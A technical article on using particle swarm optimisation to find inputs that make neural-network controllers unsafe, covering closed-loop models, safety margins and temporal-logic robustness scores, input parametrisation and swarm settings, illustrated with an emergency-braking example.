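# Particle swarm optimisation as a way to find inputs that make learned controllers unsafe

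## Learned controllers and the inputs that can make them fail

Particle swarm optimisation (PSO) is a search method for problems in which the searcher can do little more than try an input and record its score. It keeps a population of trial inputs, called particles, and moves them step by step towards the best inputs found so far. Engineers usually run such a search to improve a design, but in safety testing they treat an input as better the closer it brings a machine to an accident. The machines discussed here have a learned controller, which is a trained model, usually a neural network, that maps measurements of a physical or simulated system to commands for that system.

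Engineers traditionally designed controllers by hand, from the mechanics of the machine. Neural networks have since become popular because they can take in camera images and other rich measurements, and can steer machines that hand-designed controllers could not, such as snake robots and dexterous robot hands. Developers train them either by reinforcement learning, in which the controller improves through trial and error, or by imitation of a human operator or an older controller. Neither method guarantees good behaviour in situations unlike those seen in training. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* that neural network controllers often come without any certificate of safe behaviour.

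### The closed loop

The system under control is the plant: a car, a drone, a levitated ball. Controller and plant together form a closed loop, because every command changes the measurement that follows it. Sensors measure the plant, and the controller computes a command from the measurement. Brakes, motors or other actuators carry out the command for a fraction of a second. By then the plant has moved to a new state, the sensors measure that state, and the cycle repeats. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one turn of it as

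$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \bigl(F(x_t) + B\,u(x_t) + \epsilon_t\bigr)\,\delta$$

where $x_t$ is the state of the plant at step $t$, $F(x_t)$ the change that physics alone would produce, $u(x_t)$ the controller's command, $B$ a matrix that converts commands into motion, $\epsilon_t$ a disturbance from some permitted set, and $\delta$ the length of the step. An unsafe state is one that the safety requirement forbids, such as a collision. A run is safe if it never enters one.

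Emergency braking makes a good small example. A car approaches a stopped obstacle, and a neural network sets the braking force. The state is a pair of numbers, the gap $d$ to the obstacle and the speed $v$. In the version that Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, use, the loop runs 20 times a second:

$$d_{k+1} = d_k - v_k\,\Delta t, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k - a_k\,\Delta t, \qquad \Delta t = 0.05\ \text{s}$$

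The deceleration $a_k$ rises with the braking force, and the car must stop before the gap reaches zero. The network receives a camera image. In a simpler version, it receives the gap and the speed directly, and the initial speed $v_0$ and initial gap $d_0$ then determine the whole run. These are the two search variables, so every possible test is a point in a rectangle. The simulated car in *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression (2020)* starts at 90 to 100 km/h, about 100 m from the obstacle, and its controller is rewarded during training for stopping 1 to 3 m short of it.

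Part of the rectangle is useless for testing the network because no controller could avoid a collision from there. For example, if the brakes can deliver at most 8 m/s², a car at 25 m/s (90 km/h) needs just under 40 m to stop, so it will hit an obstacle 30 m away whatever the controller does. The useful starts are those from which a good controller would stop in time.

### Why good average performance is not enough

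Reinforcement learning improves a controller's average reward over the situations that come up in training, so rare situations have little influence on the result. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, found this problem in a network that drives a car behind other cars in a motorway simulator. The simulated traffic rarely braked hard. When the researchers made the car in front perform an emergency stop, the network's car crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, all from starting states in which correct control would have avoided a collision.

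They then trained a smaller network on many more emergency stops. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but a mathematical analysis returned 11,059 regions of inputs in which its choice of action broke the conditions for provably safe driving. The researchers simulated one representative input from each region and got 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with a braking car in front. In 181 and 40 of these runs, respectively, the car crashed even under full braking, which should have been impossible. The researchers traced this to the simulator's coarse time step. With a finer step, the network itself still crashed in almost every case.

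The two results are compatible. A thousand runs without a crash show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the crash rate is below about 0.3 per cent, but only for situations drawn in the same way as the test runs. A count of regions does not give a probability either, since the regions may be small or may cover situations that seldom arise on a road. But a car fleet meets far more than a thousand situations, and random sampling will mostly test the ordinary ones. Prebet and colleagues found the dangerous inputs by exhaustively analysing a very small network (two layers of 16 neurons), but the computation this requires grows exponentially with network size. Testers of larger controllers therefore need some way to search for dangerous inputs.

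### One wrong output is not yet a failure

Much of the research on fragile neural networks concerns adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly and deliberately to make a classifier mislabel them. A classifier has failed as soon as it gives the wrong label, but a controller in a closed loop issues another command a moment later, based on a new measurement, and whether an error matters depends on the plant's state at the time.

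In the braking example, the harm from a wrong output depends on the gap to the obstacle. The car is travelling at 25 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s². From a gap of 100 m, the network could output "no braking" 48 times in a row, for 2.4 seconds, and full braking from then on would still stop the car about 0.3 m short of the obstacle. From a gap of 40 m, a single such output causes a collision, because the car covers 1.25 m in one step. Errors that would be harmless individually can also add up to a collision. Steady braking at 3.2 m/s² stops the car in about 98 m, whereas 3.0 m/s² takes about 105 m. With the obstacle 100 m away, a controller whose every command is about 6 per cent too weak drives into it, although no single command looks badly wrong.

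Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) base a test method on this dependence in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*. Their braking system uses an image classifier to detect obstacles. They work out which combinations of initial speed and gap are safe if the classifier is always right, and which remain safe if it is always wrong. A misclassified image can decide the outcome only for combinations that are safe in the first case but not the second, so they search for misclassified images there. They count one as a failure only if a simulation of the complete system violates the requirement.

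Testing the network alone can therefore flag errors that would do no harm in the closed loop, and it can pass a network whose small errors add up there. In *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, Tran, Xiang and Johnson (2020) distinguish requirements on the outputs of an isolated network from requirements on the states of the plant in a closed loop.

### What a tester can vary

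The smallest search space is the starting state, which is speed and gap for the braking car, or position, velocity and tilt for a drone. The tester sets this state directly in a simulator, while on the road it results from traffic and the car's earlier actions.

A disturbance over time is a sequence of values, one for each step, such as gusts of wind, a changing slope, or the speed of a car in front. It makes the search much harder, because five seconds of a single disturbance at 20 steps a second is already 100 numbers. Testers therefore often describe the sequence by a curve with a few parameters. Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, instead search over the starting state and the full input signal together.

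The tester can also change the sensor readings on their way into the controller, or the commands on their way out. Such changes can come from sensor noise, worn actuators, or an attacker who has broken into the car's electronics or feeds its sensors a false signal. The test is meaningful only if the size of the change is limited, because a tester with unlimited control over the brake command could crash any car. The tester cannot freely choose a sequence of camera images, because each image depends on where the car is. Cai and colleagues replace the camera with a generator network that produces an image from the current distance and four other numbers, each of which they vary within a narrow range.

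The surroundings are everything else outside the machine, such as the number of other cars and how they drive, the positions of obstacles, and the weather. Elimelech and colleagues argue that the surroundings are the natural thing to vary for machines with rich sensors. The tester describes a scene, and the simulator generates the sensor readings from it. Some of the scene's settings, such as the number of cars, are whole numbers or categories, which some search methods handle poorly.

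The literature does not distinguish these inputs very carefully. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation*, an introduction for general readers, groups sensor noise, other road users and weather as "disturbances" and attributes them all to an "adversary", even where no attacker is involved. The distinction matters once a search finds a failure. The tester controls every input in a simulation, so the failure is only as worrying as the chance that nature, other drivers or an attacker will produce the same input in the real world. A crash from an ordinary speed and gap calls for a better controller, but if the crash requires write access to the brake command, securing the electronics better may be more sensible.

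### Falsification, verification and access

A counterexample is an input that leads to a violation of the requirement. Falsification is the search for a counterexample, and verification is a proof that a stated set of inputs contains none. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), $f$ maps an input $x$ to the resulting sequence of states, and $\psi$ is the safety requirement. Falsification looks for an $x$ with $f(x) \notin \psi$, and verification shows that $f(x) \in \psi$ for every permitted $x$. One counterexample is enough to show that the controller does not meet the requirement. A falsification run that finds none does not prove that the controller meets it, but adds some confidence, depending on how well the search covered the space.

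Falsification is useful mainly because a proof of safety is not always available, as the braking benchmark shows. Cai and colleagues divided the rectangle of gaps and speeds into 10,000 cells, ran 5,000 simulations in each to find failures, and tried to prove the remaining cells safe. For one image-based controller, 3,868 cells ended up with neither a counterexample nor a proof. In September 2026 Akinwande and colleagues settled 1,116 of these with a faster method. That leaves 2,752 cells, more than a quarter of the rectangle, even though the plant has only two state variables. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems (2026)*, from the same month, also describes the benchmark as open. Verification does better when the controller is small and receives the state directly. For such controllers, Akinwande and colleagues certified six of eight standard test problems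 whose requirements do hold.

The available methods also depend on what the tester can access. White-box access includes the network's weights and the plant's equations, and proofs generally need both. With black-box access, the tester can only supply inputs and record results. Grey-box access lies in between. For example, Yaghoubi and Fainekos do not need the equations or the network's architecture, but they use the simulation software to obtain a linear approximation of the closed loop at points along each run. A tester may also have different levels of access to the controller and the plant. A company may have all the weights of its own network but test it on a simulator whose code it has never seen. Corso and colleagues also count a system as a black box if it is too complex to reason about explicitly, which covers most large networks even when their weights are available.

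Gradient-based attacks make a bad input worse by computing how the outcome changes with each input variable and following that derivative, but many simulators supply no derivatives. Dreossi and colleagues note that developers often build such models in C, C++ or Simulink (a graphical modelling tool), with third-party parts that are opaque or poorly specified. A population-based method needs only a score for each run, such as how close the car came to the obstacle. It simulates a set of trial inputs and uses their scores to choose the next set. Genetic algorithms do this by recombining and mutating the inputs, and particle swarms do it by moving them. These methods need many simulations, which account for most of the computation in a test when the simulator is detailed. Elimelech and colleagues observe that evolutionary searches seem less popular for falsification today than methods that fit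 a statistical model to past runs and use it to choose the next one.

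## Turning "unsafe" into a number that can be searched

Recording only "safe" or "crash" for each test of the braking car gives a search too little information to guide it. Suppose the controller always brakes at 6 m/s² and the obstacle is 40 m away. The car stops in time from 20 m/s and from 21 m/s, but hits the obstacle from 22 m/s. The first two runs get the same score, so comparing them doesn't show that a higher speed is worse. Until a trial happens to crash, the search is just random sampling.

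The gap left over when the car stops does give that hint. A car that brakes at a constant rate $a$ from speed $v_0$ needs $v_0^2/2a$ to stop, so a run that starts at gap $d_0$ ends with

$$\rho(v_0, d_0) = d_0 - \frac{v_0^2}{2a}$$

From 20 m/s the car needs 33.3 m to stop, which leaves 6.7 m. From 21 m/s only about 3.3 m remain. From 25 m/s the car needs 52.1 m, so $\rho$ is −12.1 m. The loop of 20 steps a second adds about half a metre to each stopping distance. Near 20 m/s, each extra metre per second reduces the remaining distance by roughly 3.5 m, so a search can use $\rho$ to rank safe runs by how close they came to a crash. The crash from 25 m/s is a fair counterexample because full braking at 8 m/s² would have stopped the car with just under a metre left.

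### The safety margin

The number $\rho$ is the safety margin of the run. More generally, let $U$ be the set of unsafe states. The margin is the smallest signed distance to $U$ over the whole run:

$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le T} \mathrm{sd}(x_t, U), \qquad \mathrm{sd}(x, U) = \begin{cases} \inf_{y \in U} \lVert x - y \rVert & \text{if } x \notin U \\ -\inf_{y \notin U} \lVert x - y \rVert & \text{if } x \in U \end{cases}$$

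Outside $U$, the signed distance is the distance to the nearest unsafe state. Inside $U$, it is minus the distance to the boundary of $U$. The definition takes the minimum over time because a run is unsafe if it enters $U$ even for a moment. Hoxha, Dokhanchi and Fainekos (2015), in *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the same construction with the permitted set in place of the unsafe one, so their distance is positive inside the permitted set.

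In the braking example, $U$ contains every state with $d \le 0$, and the signed distance is the gap. A margin of −12.1 m is therefore possible only if the simulator lets the car continue through the obstacle. If the simulator halts at contact, every crash scores about zero, and the tester needs another measure of severity, such as the impact speed (12 m/s for the car that started at 25 m/s). This matters only if the tester wants to find the worst crash. The basic search loop in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) keeps the lowest margin found so far and stops at the first negative one.

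*Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) describes the margin as the amount by which a trajectory can change before the verdict changes. With a margin of 6.7 m, any run whose gap always stays within 6.7 m of the original run's gap is also safe. This tolerance applies to the trajectory, not the input. Raising the initial speed by only 1.9 m/s reduces the margin to zero.

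Testers build other scores the same way, such as collision scores for rovers. To test stability, they can measure how much a run breaks a Lyapunov condition, which requires some energy-like quantity to keep falling.

### Requirements with several parts

A controller that never lets the car move will never hit anything, so real requirements usually have more than one part. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for such requirements. Its building blocks are inequalities such as $d \ge 1$. The tester combines them with "and", "or" and "not", and places them in time with "always" and "eventually". STL also has a quantitative semantics, a set of rules that turn a run into a single number, its robustness. Ernst, Zhang, Sedwards and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input*, give these rules, where $\rho(\varphi, t)$ is the robustness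 of requirement $\varphi$ at time $t$:

| Requirement | Robustness at time $t$ |
|---|---|
| $h(x) \ge 0$ | $h(x_t)$ |
| not $\varphi$ | $-\rho(\varphi, t)$ |
| $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ | $\min(\rho(\varphi_1, t),\ \rho(\varphi_2, t))$ |
| $\varphi_1$ or $\varphi_2$ | $\max(\rho(\varphi_1, t),\ \rho(\varphi_2, t))$ |
| always $\varphi$, from $a$ to $b$ seconds ahead | $\min$ of $\rho(\varphi, t')$ over $t' \in [t+a, t+b]$ |
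| eventually $\varphi$, from $a$ to $b$ seconds ahead | $\max$ of $\rho(\varphi, t')$ over $t' \in [t+a, t+b]$ |

An "and" takes the lower of its parts' scores, because it fails as soon as one part fails. "Always" is an "and" over every moment in the window, and "eventually" is an "or" over the same moments. If the final score is positive, the run meets the requirement. If it is negative, the run does not, and if it is exactly zero, the score cannot be used to decide. The braking margin above is the robustness of "always $d \ge 0$".

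Here is a two-part requirement for the braking car. During the first six seconds it must always stay at least 1 m from the obstacle, and at some moment it must come within 5 m of it. In symbols, with $\mathbf{G}$ for "always" and $\mathbf{F}$ for "eventually":

$$\varphi = \mathbf{G}_{[0,6]}(d \ge 1) \ \wedge\ \mathbf{F}_{[0,6]}(d \le 5)$$

The "always" part scores the smallest gap minus 1, and the "eventually" part scores 5 minus the smallest gap. From a starting gap of 40 m, with braking at 6 m/s² as before:

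| Initial speed | Smallest gap (m) | "Always" part | "Eventually" part | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 6.67 | 5.67 | −1.67 | −1.67 |
| 21 m/s | 3.25 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 25 m/s | −12.08 | −13.08 | 17.08 | −13.08 |

Two of the three runs break the requirement, but only one ends in a crash. In the other, the car started at 20 m/s and stopped too early. A negative score therefore indicates danger only if the part of the requirement that made it negative is about safety.

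The rules also nest. A standard test problem with a learned controller is a magnet that a neural network holds at a moving target height above an electromagnet. Zhang, Arcaini and Hasuo (2020), in *Constraining Counterexamples in Hybrid System Falsification*, require that whenever the magnet is not close to its target, it gets close within two seconds and then stays close for one second. Let $c(t)$ be the permitted error minus the actual error, so that $c$ is positive when the magnet is close. The robustness is then

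$$\rho = \min_{t \in [0,16]} \max\Bigl( c(t),\ \max_{s \in [t,\,t+2]}\ \min_{r \in [s,\,s+1]} c(r) \Bigr)$$

In the version that permits an error of 0.083 at a target of 2, 20 of 30 searches found a violation. The searches used CMA-ES, which draws a population of trial inputs from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts the distribution towards the best of them. Most of the experiments on scoring use CMA-ES, and none described here uses a particle swarm, but a swarm can minimise the same score.

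### From an input signal to a short vector

To describe a disturbance over time by a few parameters, testers usually choose its values at a few moments. In an example from Hoxha and colleagues, 30 seconds of throttle become six values between 0 and 100, one every five seconds. Such values are control points, and some rule has to fill in the signal between them. Holding each value until the next gives a piecewise-constant signal. Linear interpolation joins control points $\lambda_i$ at times $t_i$ by straight lines:

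$$u(t) = \lambda_i + \frac{t - t_i}{t_{i+1} - t_i}\,(\lambda_{i+1} - \lambda_i), \qquad t_i \le t \le t_{i+1}$$

*Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (Sato, Waga and Hasuo, 2020) gives the dimension of the search as the number of control points times the number of input variables. If the variables have different numbers of control points, the tester adds these numbers up. With a control point every second, the five-second disturbance that took 100 numbers when specified at every time step takes only six. A grid with ten values for each number then has a million points instead of $10^{100}$.

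*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives an example in which a simulated car with automatic transmission must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds of a 50-second run. Each input is ten numbers, with seven control points for the throttle and three for the brake. With the brake off, full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 in the first 20 seconds, a margin of about +0.4. Full throttle throughout gives 120.2, a margin of about −0.2, so it is a counterexample.

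Any driver could have guessed that nearly full throttle at all the early points, with hardly any brake, would be unsafe. Uniform random sampling never found such an input in ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations each, because a random vector seldom has that combination. A search with only a yes/no verdict would have had the same difficulty.

Fewer control points make the search easier but exclude some inputs. Seven points over 50 seconds are more than eight seconds apart, so they cannot represent a one-second press of the brake. A search that finds nothing unsafe has therefore tested the controller only against slowly changing inputs. However, Ernst and colleagues observe that simple, coarse inputs solve typical falsification problems either immediately or after small changes. Their search starts with a few long segments, mostly at extreme values, and gradually adds finer ones.

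The choice of parametrisation also affects comparisons between tools. ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for these tools, poses its problems in two versions. One lets each participant choose the parametrisation, and the other prescribes piecewise-constant inputs with evenly spaced control points. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) notes that the magnet's two versions have the same requirements and differ only in the input. A tool's simulation count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version it was run on.

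### Keeping the inputs within limits

Limits on size are easy to enforce. If each number $z_i$ has a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$, the search can pull any trial that strays outside back to the nearest permitted point:

$$z_i \leftarrow \min(\max(z_i, l_i), u_i)$$

This is projection, and it requires no simulation. When $R$ limits the overall size of a disturbance, the search instead multiplies the whole vector $z$ by $R/\lVert z \rVert$ whenever its length exceeds $R$. Linear interpolation also keeps the signal within the limits between control points, whereas an ordinary cubic spline can overshoot them.

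Realism is harder, because an input can respect every size limit and still be absurd. Zhang and colleagues searched the automatic-transmission car for violations of a speed limit and found one in all 30 searches, but only one of the 30 inputs obeyed the rule against pressing the throttle and brake together.

Zhang and colleagues prefer to penalise inputs that break such a rule, according to how badly they break it. Discarding these inputs would leave the search with no information from most of its trials. Let $\rho_\psi(u)$ be the robustness of the realism rule $\psi$ for input $u$, and $\rho_\varphi$ the robustness of the safety requirement. Their simplest method minimises $\max(-\rho_\psi(u), \rho_\varphi)$, which is negative only if the input is realistic and the run violates the requirement.

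Another of their methods gives the rule strict priority. It scales the violation of the rule to between 0 and 1, rounds it up to one of nine steps and multiplies the step number by ten. It then adds the safety score, scaled to between 0 and 9, so every unrealistic input scores at least 10 and every realistic one at most 9. Since the rule concerns only the input, a faster variant skips the simulation for any input that breaks the rule.

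No method was best in every test. With the rule about the two pedals, the simple maximum found realistic violations of the speed limit in 18 of 30 searches, strict priority in 2 and the faster variant in none. For the neural magnet controller, none of the 20 violations from the unrestricted search obeyed a rule that the target must not be lower six seconds later. When the score included this rule, the simple maximum found violations in 11 of 30 searches, strict priority in 16 and the faster variant in 15. Realistic inputs can therefore make this controller fail, but less easily than the unrestricted search suggested.

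Sometimes the tester can avoid penalties by choosing better variables. For example, using a single variable between −1 and 1 for both pedals, with negative values for the brake and positive values for the throttle, makes it impossible to press both at once.

### Where the score fails as a guide

A low margin is only a heuristic sign that a violation is near. Ernst and colleagues note that a search that only moves downhill can get stuck in a local optimum, where every small change raises the score although a violation exists elsewhere. Song and colleagues tested controllers trained by reinforcement learning on industrial models and concluded that existing falsification methods, mostly designed for traditional controllers, were not effective enough for these controllers. They evaluated whole methods, so their result does not show how much of the problem comes from the score.

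The search can only guess in flat regions, where small changes in the input leave the score unchanged. Sato and colleagues use a requirement that the car reach third gear, and its score changes only in whole steps because gears do. The parametrisation can also create flat directions. In the ten-number example, the last two throttle values apply more than 40 seconds into the run, so they cannot affect a speed limit that covers only the first 20 seconds, though the search still has to choose values for them.

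When a requirement combines quantities in different units, the one with larger numbers can mask the other. For example, a car's speed might have to exceed 20 whenever its engine turns faster than 4,000 rpm. At each moment, the score is the larger of $4000 - \text{rpm}$ and $\text{speed} - 20$. At 1,500 rpm the score is 2,500 whatever the speed, so the search gets no information about speed. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call this the scale problem. A particle swarm only compares scores, so multiplying the whole score by ten would make no difference to it, but multiplying one part by ten can change which part sets the score.

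They measured the effect by changing the units of speed while keeping the car and the requirement the same. The requirement was that speed stay below 134 and engine speed below 4,780 rpm for 30 seconds. CMA-ES found a violation in 15 of 30 searches with the original units, in all 30 when the speed values were a hundred times smaller, and in none when they were ten times larger.

The version with no successes had brought both quantities to a similar scale, which is the obvious fix. Suppose a run peaks at a speed of 120 and at 4,700 rpm. In the original units the margins are 14 and 80, so the smaller margin, for speed, sets the score. With speed multiplied by ten, the margins are 140 and 80, so the engine margin sets it instead. The search then pushed the engine towards 4,780 rpm, a limit that this car cannot break, which lowered the score without bringing the car any nearer to a violation.

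When a requirement joins two parts with "and", a better solution is to search on each part separately, because violating either part violates the whole requirement. The 2019 method does this and gives more simulations to the part whose margin has fallen further relative to its starting value. It succeeded in 27 to 29 of 30 searches at every scale. An "or" is harder to handle because both parts must fail at the same moment.

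The minima and maxima put corners in the score. In the two-part braking requirement, the score rises as the car stops closer to the obstacle, peaks at 2 when it stops 3 m away, and then falls. The score has no derivative at the peak, but it does not jump. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that the robustness changes at a bounded rate with the trajectory if the inequalities at the bottom of the formula do. The trajectory may still jump when the input changes slightly, for instance if the car shifts gear a moment earlier.

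A particle swarm needs no derivative, so corners in the score affect it less than they affect a gradient method. But taking the minimum also discards information. The score depends on the trajectory at a single critical time, so a run with one near miss can score the same as a run with five. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues mention smoother alternatives that replace the hard minima and maxima with averages or sums. The tester should still confirm any failure with the exact margin, because a plain average of the gap over time can stay positive in a run that includes a collision.

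The same two-part requirement can let a search lower the score without finding more dangerous behaviour. If its first trials stop 4 m from the obstacle, the smallest change that lowers the score is to stop earlier, and the search ends with a car that halts harmlessly 6 m away. A tester looking for crashes can avoid this by leaving the "eventually" part out of the score. Distance alone can also be a poor measure of danger. A 3 m gap is safe for a car at rest but dangerous at 30 m/s, so for a car in traffic the time left before a collision may be a better score.

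The plain braking margin has a similar weakness. It is lowest for starts from which no controller could stop in time. At 25 m/s, for example, it is −22.1 m from a start at 30 m, compared with −12.1 m from 40 m. A search for the lowest margin will therefore drift towards these useless starts. For this car, the tester can add the input limit $d_0 \ge v_0^2/16$, which excludes every start from which full braking would fail. A more complicated plant may have no such formula, in which case the tester can repeat each failed run with the best known emergency manoeuvre. If that run also crashes, the start is probably not a useful counterexample.

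## How a particle swarm searches

Particle swarm optimisation grew out of computer simulations of bird flocks. Kennedy and Eberhart introduced it in *Particle Swarm Optimization* (1995). In one of their simulations, a flock of 15 to 30 birds had to find a "cornfield", the point on the screen where a score fell to zero. The program stored the best place each bird had visited and the best place the flock had found. At every step, it adjusted each bird's velocity towards both places by random amounts. When these adjustments were large, the whole flock reached the cornfield within a few steps.

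Kennedy and Eberhart then removed parts of the program to see which ones the search needed. The birds did not have to match their neighbours' velocities, but a version without momentum was poor at finding the best point. Another version replaced the two random pulls with a single pull towards the midpoint of the two stored places. This version tended to settle at that midpoint whether or not the score there was good.

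One of the first tests of particle swarm optimisation in more than two dimensions was to train a small neural network. Each particle was a list of values for the network's 13 weights, and 20 particles needed 30.7 rounds on average, or about 600 evaluations. A safety test uses the same procedure to search over the situations the controller has to handle, while keeping the controller's weights fixed.

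### The algorithm

In a safety test, the position $x$ of a particle is one complete test input, such as an initial speed and gap, or the control points of a throttle signal. Here $x$ no longer stands for the state of the plant. The score $f(x)$ is the safety margin of the run that this input produces, and the goal is to make it as low as possible. Rescaling every variable to run from 0 to 1 is convenient. The search then goes as follows.

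1. Place the particles at random positions within the permitted limits, and give each a small random velocity or none.
2. Simulate the closed loop once for each particle and compute $f(x)$.
3. If any margin is negative, save that input as a counterexample and stop. Stop also if the budget of simulations has run out.
4. Compare each particle's margin with the lowest it has had so far. If the new margin is lower, store the current position as the particle's personal best, $p$. The global best, $g$, is the personal best with the lowest margin in the whole swarm.
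5. Compute a new velocity and position for every particle.
6. Bring any particle that has left the permitted limits back inside, and return to step 2.

Step 5 uses two formulas:

$$v' = w\,v + c_1 r_1\,(p - x) + c_2 r_2\,(g - x), \qquad x' = x + v'$$

The velocity $v$ is the particle's last step through the search space, not the speed of the car. The inertia weight $w$ sets how much of that step carries over into the next one. The coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the strength of the pulls towards the personal and the global best, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1. A prime marks the new value.

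The program draws new values of $r_1$ and $r_2$ for every particle, coordinate and round. Because each coordinate has its own random factors, the pull towards $p$ or $g$ can end anywhere in a box with one corner at $x$, not just on the straight line to that point. The update also treats each coordinate separately, so coordinates can have different units, such as metres and metres per second.

### One update by hand

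Suppose the car that always brakes at 6 m/s² starts 40 m from the obstacle, and the search varies only its initial speed, from 5 m/s (position 0) to 25 m/s (position 1). One particle is at $x = 0.2$, which is 9 m/s, and has a velocity of $v = 0.1$. Its personal best is $p = 0.3$, or 11 m/s, where the car stops 29.9 m short of the obstacle. The global best is $g = 0.8$, or 21 m/s, where the car stops 3.25 m short. The settings are $w = 0.5$ and $c_1 = c_2 = 1.5$, and the random draws are $r_1 = 0.4$ and $r_2 = 0.6$.

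| Term | Calculation | Value | Change in initial speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.0 m/s |
| Pull to personal best | 1.5 × 0.4 × (0.3 − 0.2) | 0.06 | 1.2 m/s |
| Pull to global best | 1.5 × 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.2) | 0.54 | 10.8 m/s |
| New velocity $v'$ | sum | 0.65 | 13.0 m/s |

The new position is $x' = 0.2 + 0.65 = 0.85$, which corresponds to an initial speed of 22 m/s. At that speed the car needs 40.3 m to stop, so the margin is −0.3 m and the search has found a counterexample. Most of the step came from the pull towards the global best, but the particle found the crash because it went past the global best. Kennedy and Eberhart thought much of the method's success came from this overshooting.

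Other random draws would have given a new position anywhere between 0.25 and 1.30, and one in four would have carried the particle past the upper limit of 1. The program can then move the particle to the limit, place it at random, or leave it unscored until it returns. *Particle swarm optimization* (Poli, Kennedy and Blackwell, 2007), an overview of the field, describes the choice between these rules as unsettled. If the program moves stray particles to the limit, 42 per cent of all draws in this update lead to a crash, because the limit, 25 m/s, is itself a dangerous speed, compared with only 17 per cent if it leaves them unscored.

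Moving particles to the limit suits problems where extreme inputs are the dangerous ones, such as full throttle in the car with automatic transmission. But it can leave a variable stuck at its limit. Suppose every particle and every stored best has full throttle at the first control point, and the program resets a particle's velocity to zero in any coordinate where it hits a limit. All three terms of the update are then zero for that control point, and the search never tries another value there.

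### Choosing the inertia and the pulls

The 1995 formula had no inertia weight, which amounts to $w = 1$, and used $c_1 = c_2 = 2$. Since $2r$ averages 1, each pull on its own would carry a particle to its target on average, and past it half the time. But the combination is unstable, and particles soon take larger and larger steps. Early users therefore capped every component of the velocity. Poli and colleagues note that the best cap differs from problem to problem, and that particles with capped velocities keep swinging about instead of settling into a finer search.

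Yuhui Shi and Eberhart added the inertia weight, $w$, in 1998. Poli and colleagues compare the two pulls on a particle to springs of random stiffness, and $1 - w$ to friction. A high $w$ makes the particle swing far and explore widely, while a low $w$ lets it settle.

How much friction a swarm needs follows from a simplified model like the one that Clerc and Kennedy (2002), in *The Particle Swarm-Explosion, Stability, and Convergence in a Multidimensional Complex Space*, analysed. It has one particle with one coordinate, $p$ and $g$ stay where they are, and a constant $c$ replaces the random total $c_1 r_1 + c_2 r_2$. If $e_t$ is the particle's distance from the point between $p$ and $g$ where the two pulls balance, the update becomes

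$$e_{t+1} = (1 + w - c)\,e_t - w\,e_{t-1}$$

The distance shrinks to zero from any starting state if both roots of $\lambda^2 - (1 + w - c)\lambda + w = 0$ have magnitude less than 1. For inertia weights between 0 and 1, this means $0 < c < 2(1 + w)$.

With the settings of the worked example and both random factors at their average of ½, $c$ is 1.5 and the equation reduces to $e_{t+1} = -0.5\,e_{t-1}$. Every two rounds the particle changes sides and halves its distance, so the settings are stable on average. In the worst case, both factors stay at their maximum of 1, $c$ is 3 and the roots are −1 and −½. The particle then ends up swinging from side to side by the same amount for ever, which puts the settings exactly on the border of stability.

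Clerc and Kennedy's remedy for growing velocities is a constriction factor $\chi$, which multiplies the entire right-hand side of the velocity formula:

$$v' = \chi\,\bigl[v + k_1 r_1 (p - x) + k_2 r_2 (g - x)\bigr], \qquad \chi = \frac{2}{K - 2 + \sqrt{K^2 - 4K}}, \qquad K = k_1 + k_2 > 4$$

The usual choice is $K = 4.1$ with equal pulls, which gives $\chi = 0.7298$. Multiplying out the brackets gives the ordinary formula with $w = 0.7298$ and $c_1 = c_2 = 1.496$, which are probably the most common settings today. Clerc (2004) combines them with a swarm of 20 in the tutorial slides *Particle Swarm optimisation*.

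The worked example does not follow this formula. Its values correspond to $k_1 = k_2 = 3$, so $K = 6$, for which the formula gives a factor of 0.27, but the example uses 0.5. Settings that don't match the formula can also be stable.

A better test keeps the randomness in. Poli (2009), in *Mean and Variance of the Sampling Distribution of Particle Swarm Optimizers During Stagnation*, does this and assumes only stagnation, meaning that the search is not finding any better positions, so $p$ and $g$ stay fixed. A particle's position is then a random quantity with a mean and a variance. The mean can settle while the variance grows without limit, in which case the particle jumps ever further to both sides of a fixed centre. Cleghorn and Engelbrecht (2018), in *Particle Swarm Stability*, give Poli's condition for the variance to settle too:

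$$c_1 + c_2 < \frac{24\,(1 - w^2)}{7 - 5w}$$

| Settings | $c_1 + c_2$ | Upper bound | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula, $w = 1$ | 4 | 0 | no |
| $w = 0.9$, $c_1 = c_2 = 1.5$ | 3 | 1.82 | no |
| Constriction, $w = 0.7298$ | 2.99 | 3.35 | yes |
| Worked example, $w = 0.5$ | 3 | 4.00 | yes |

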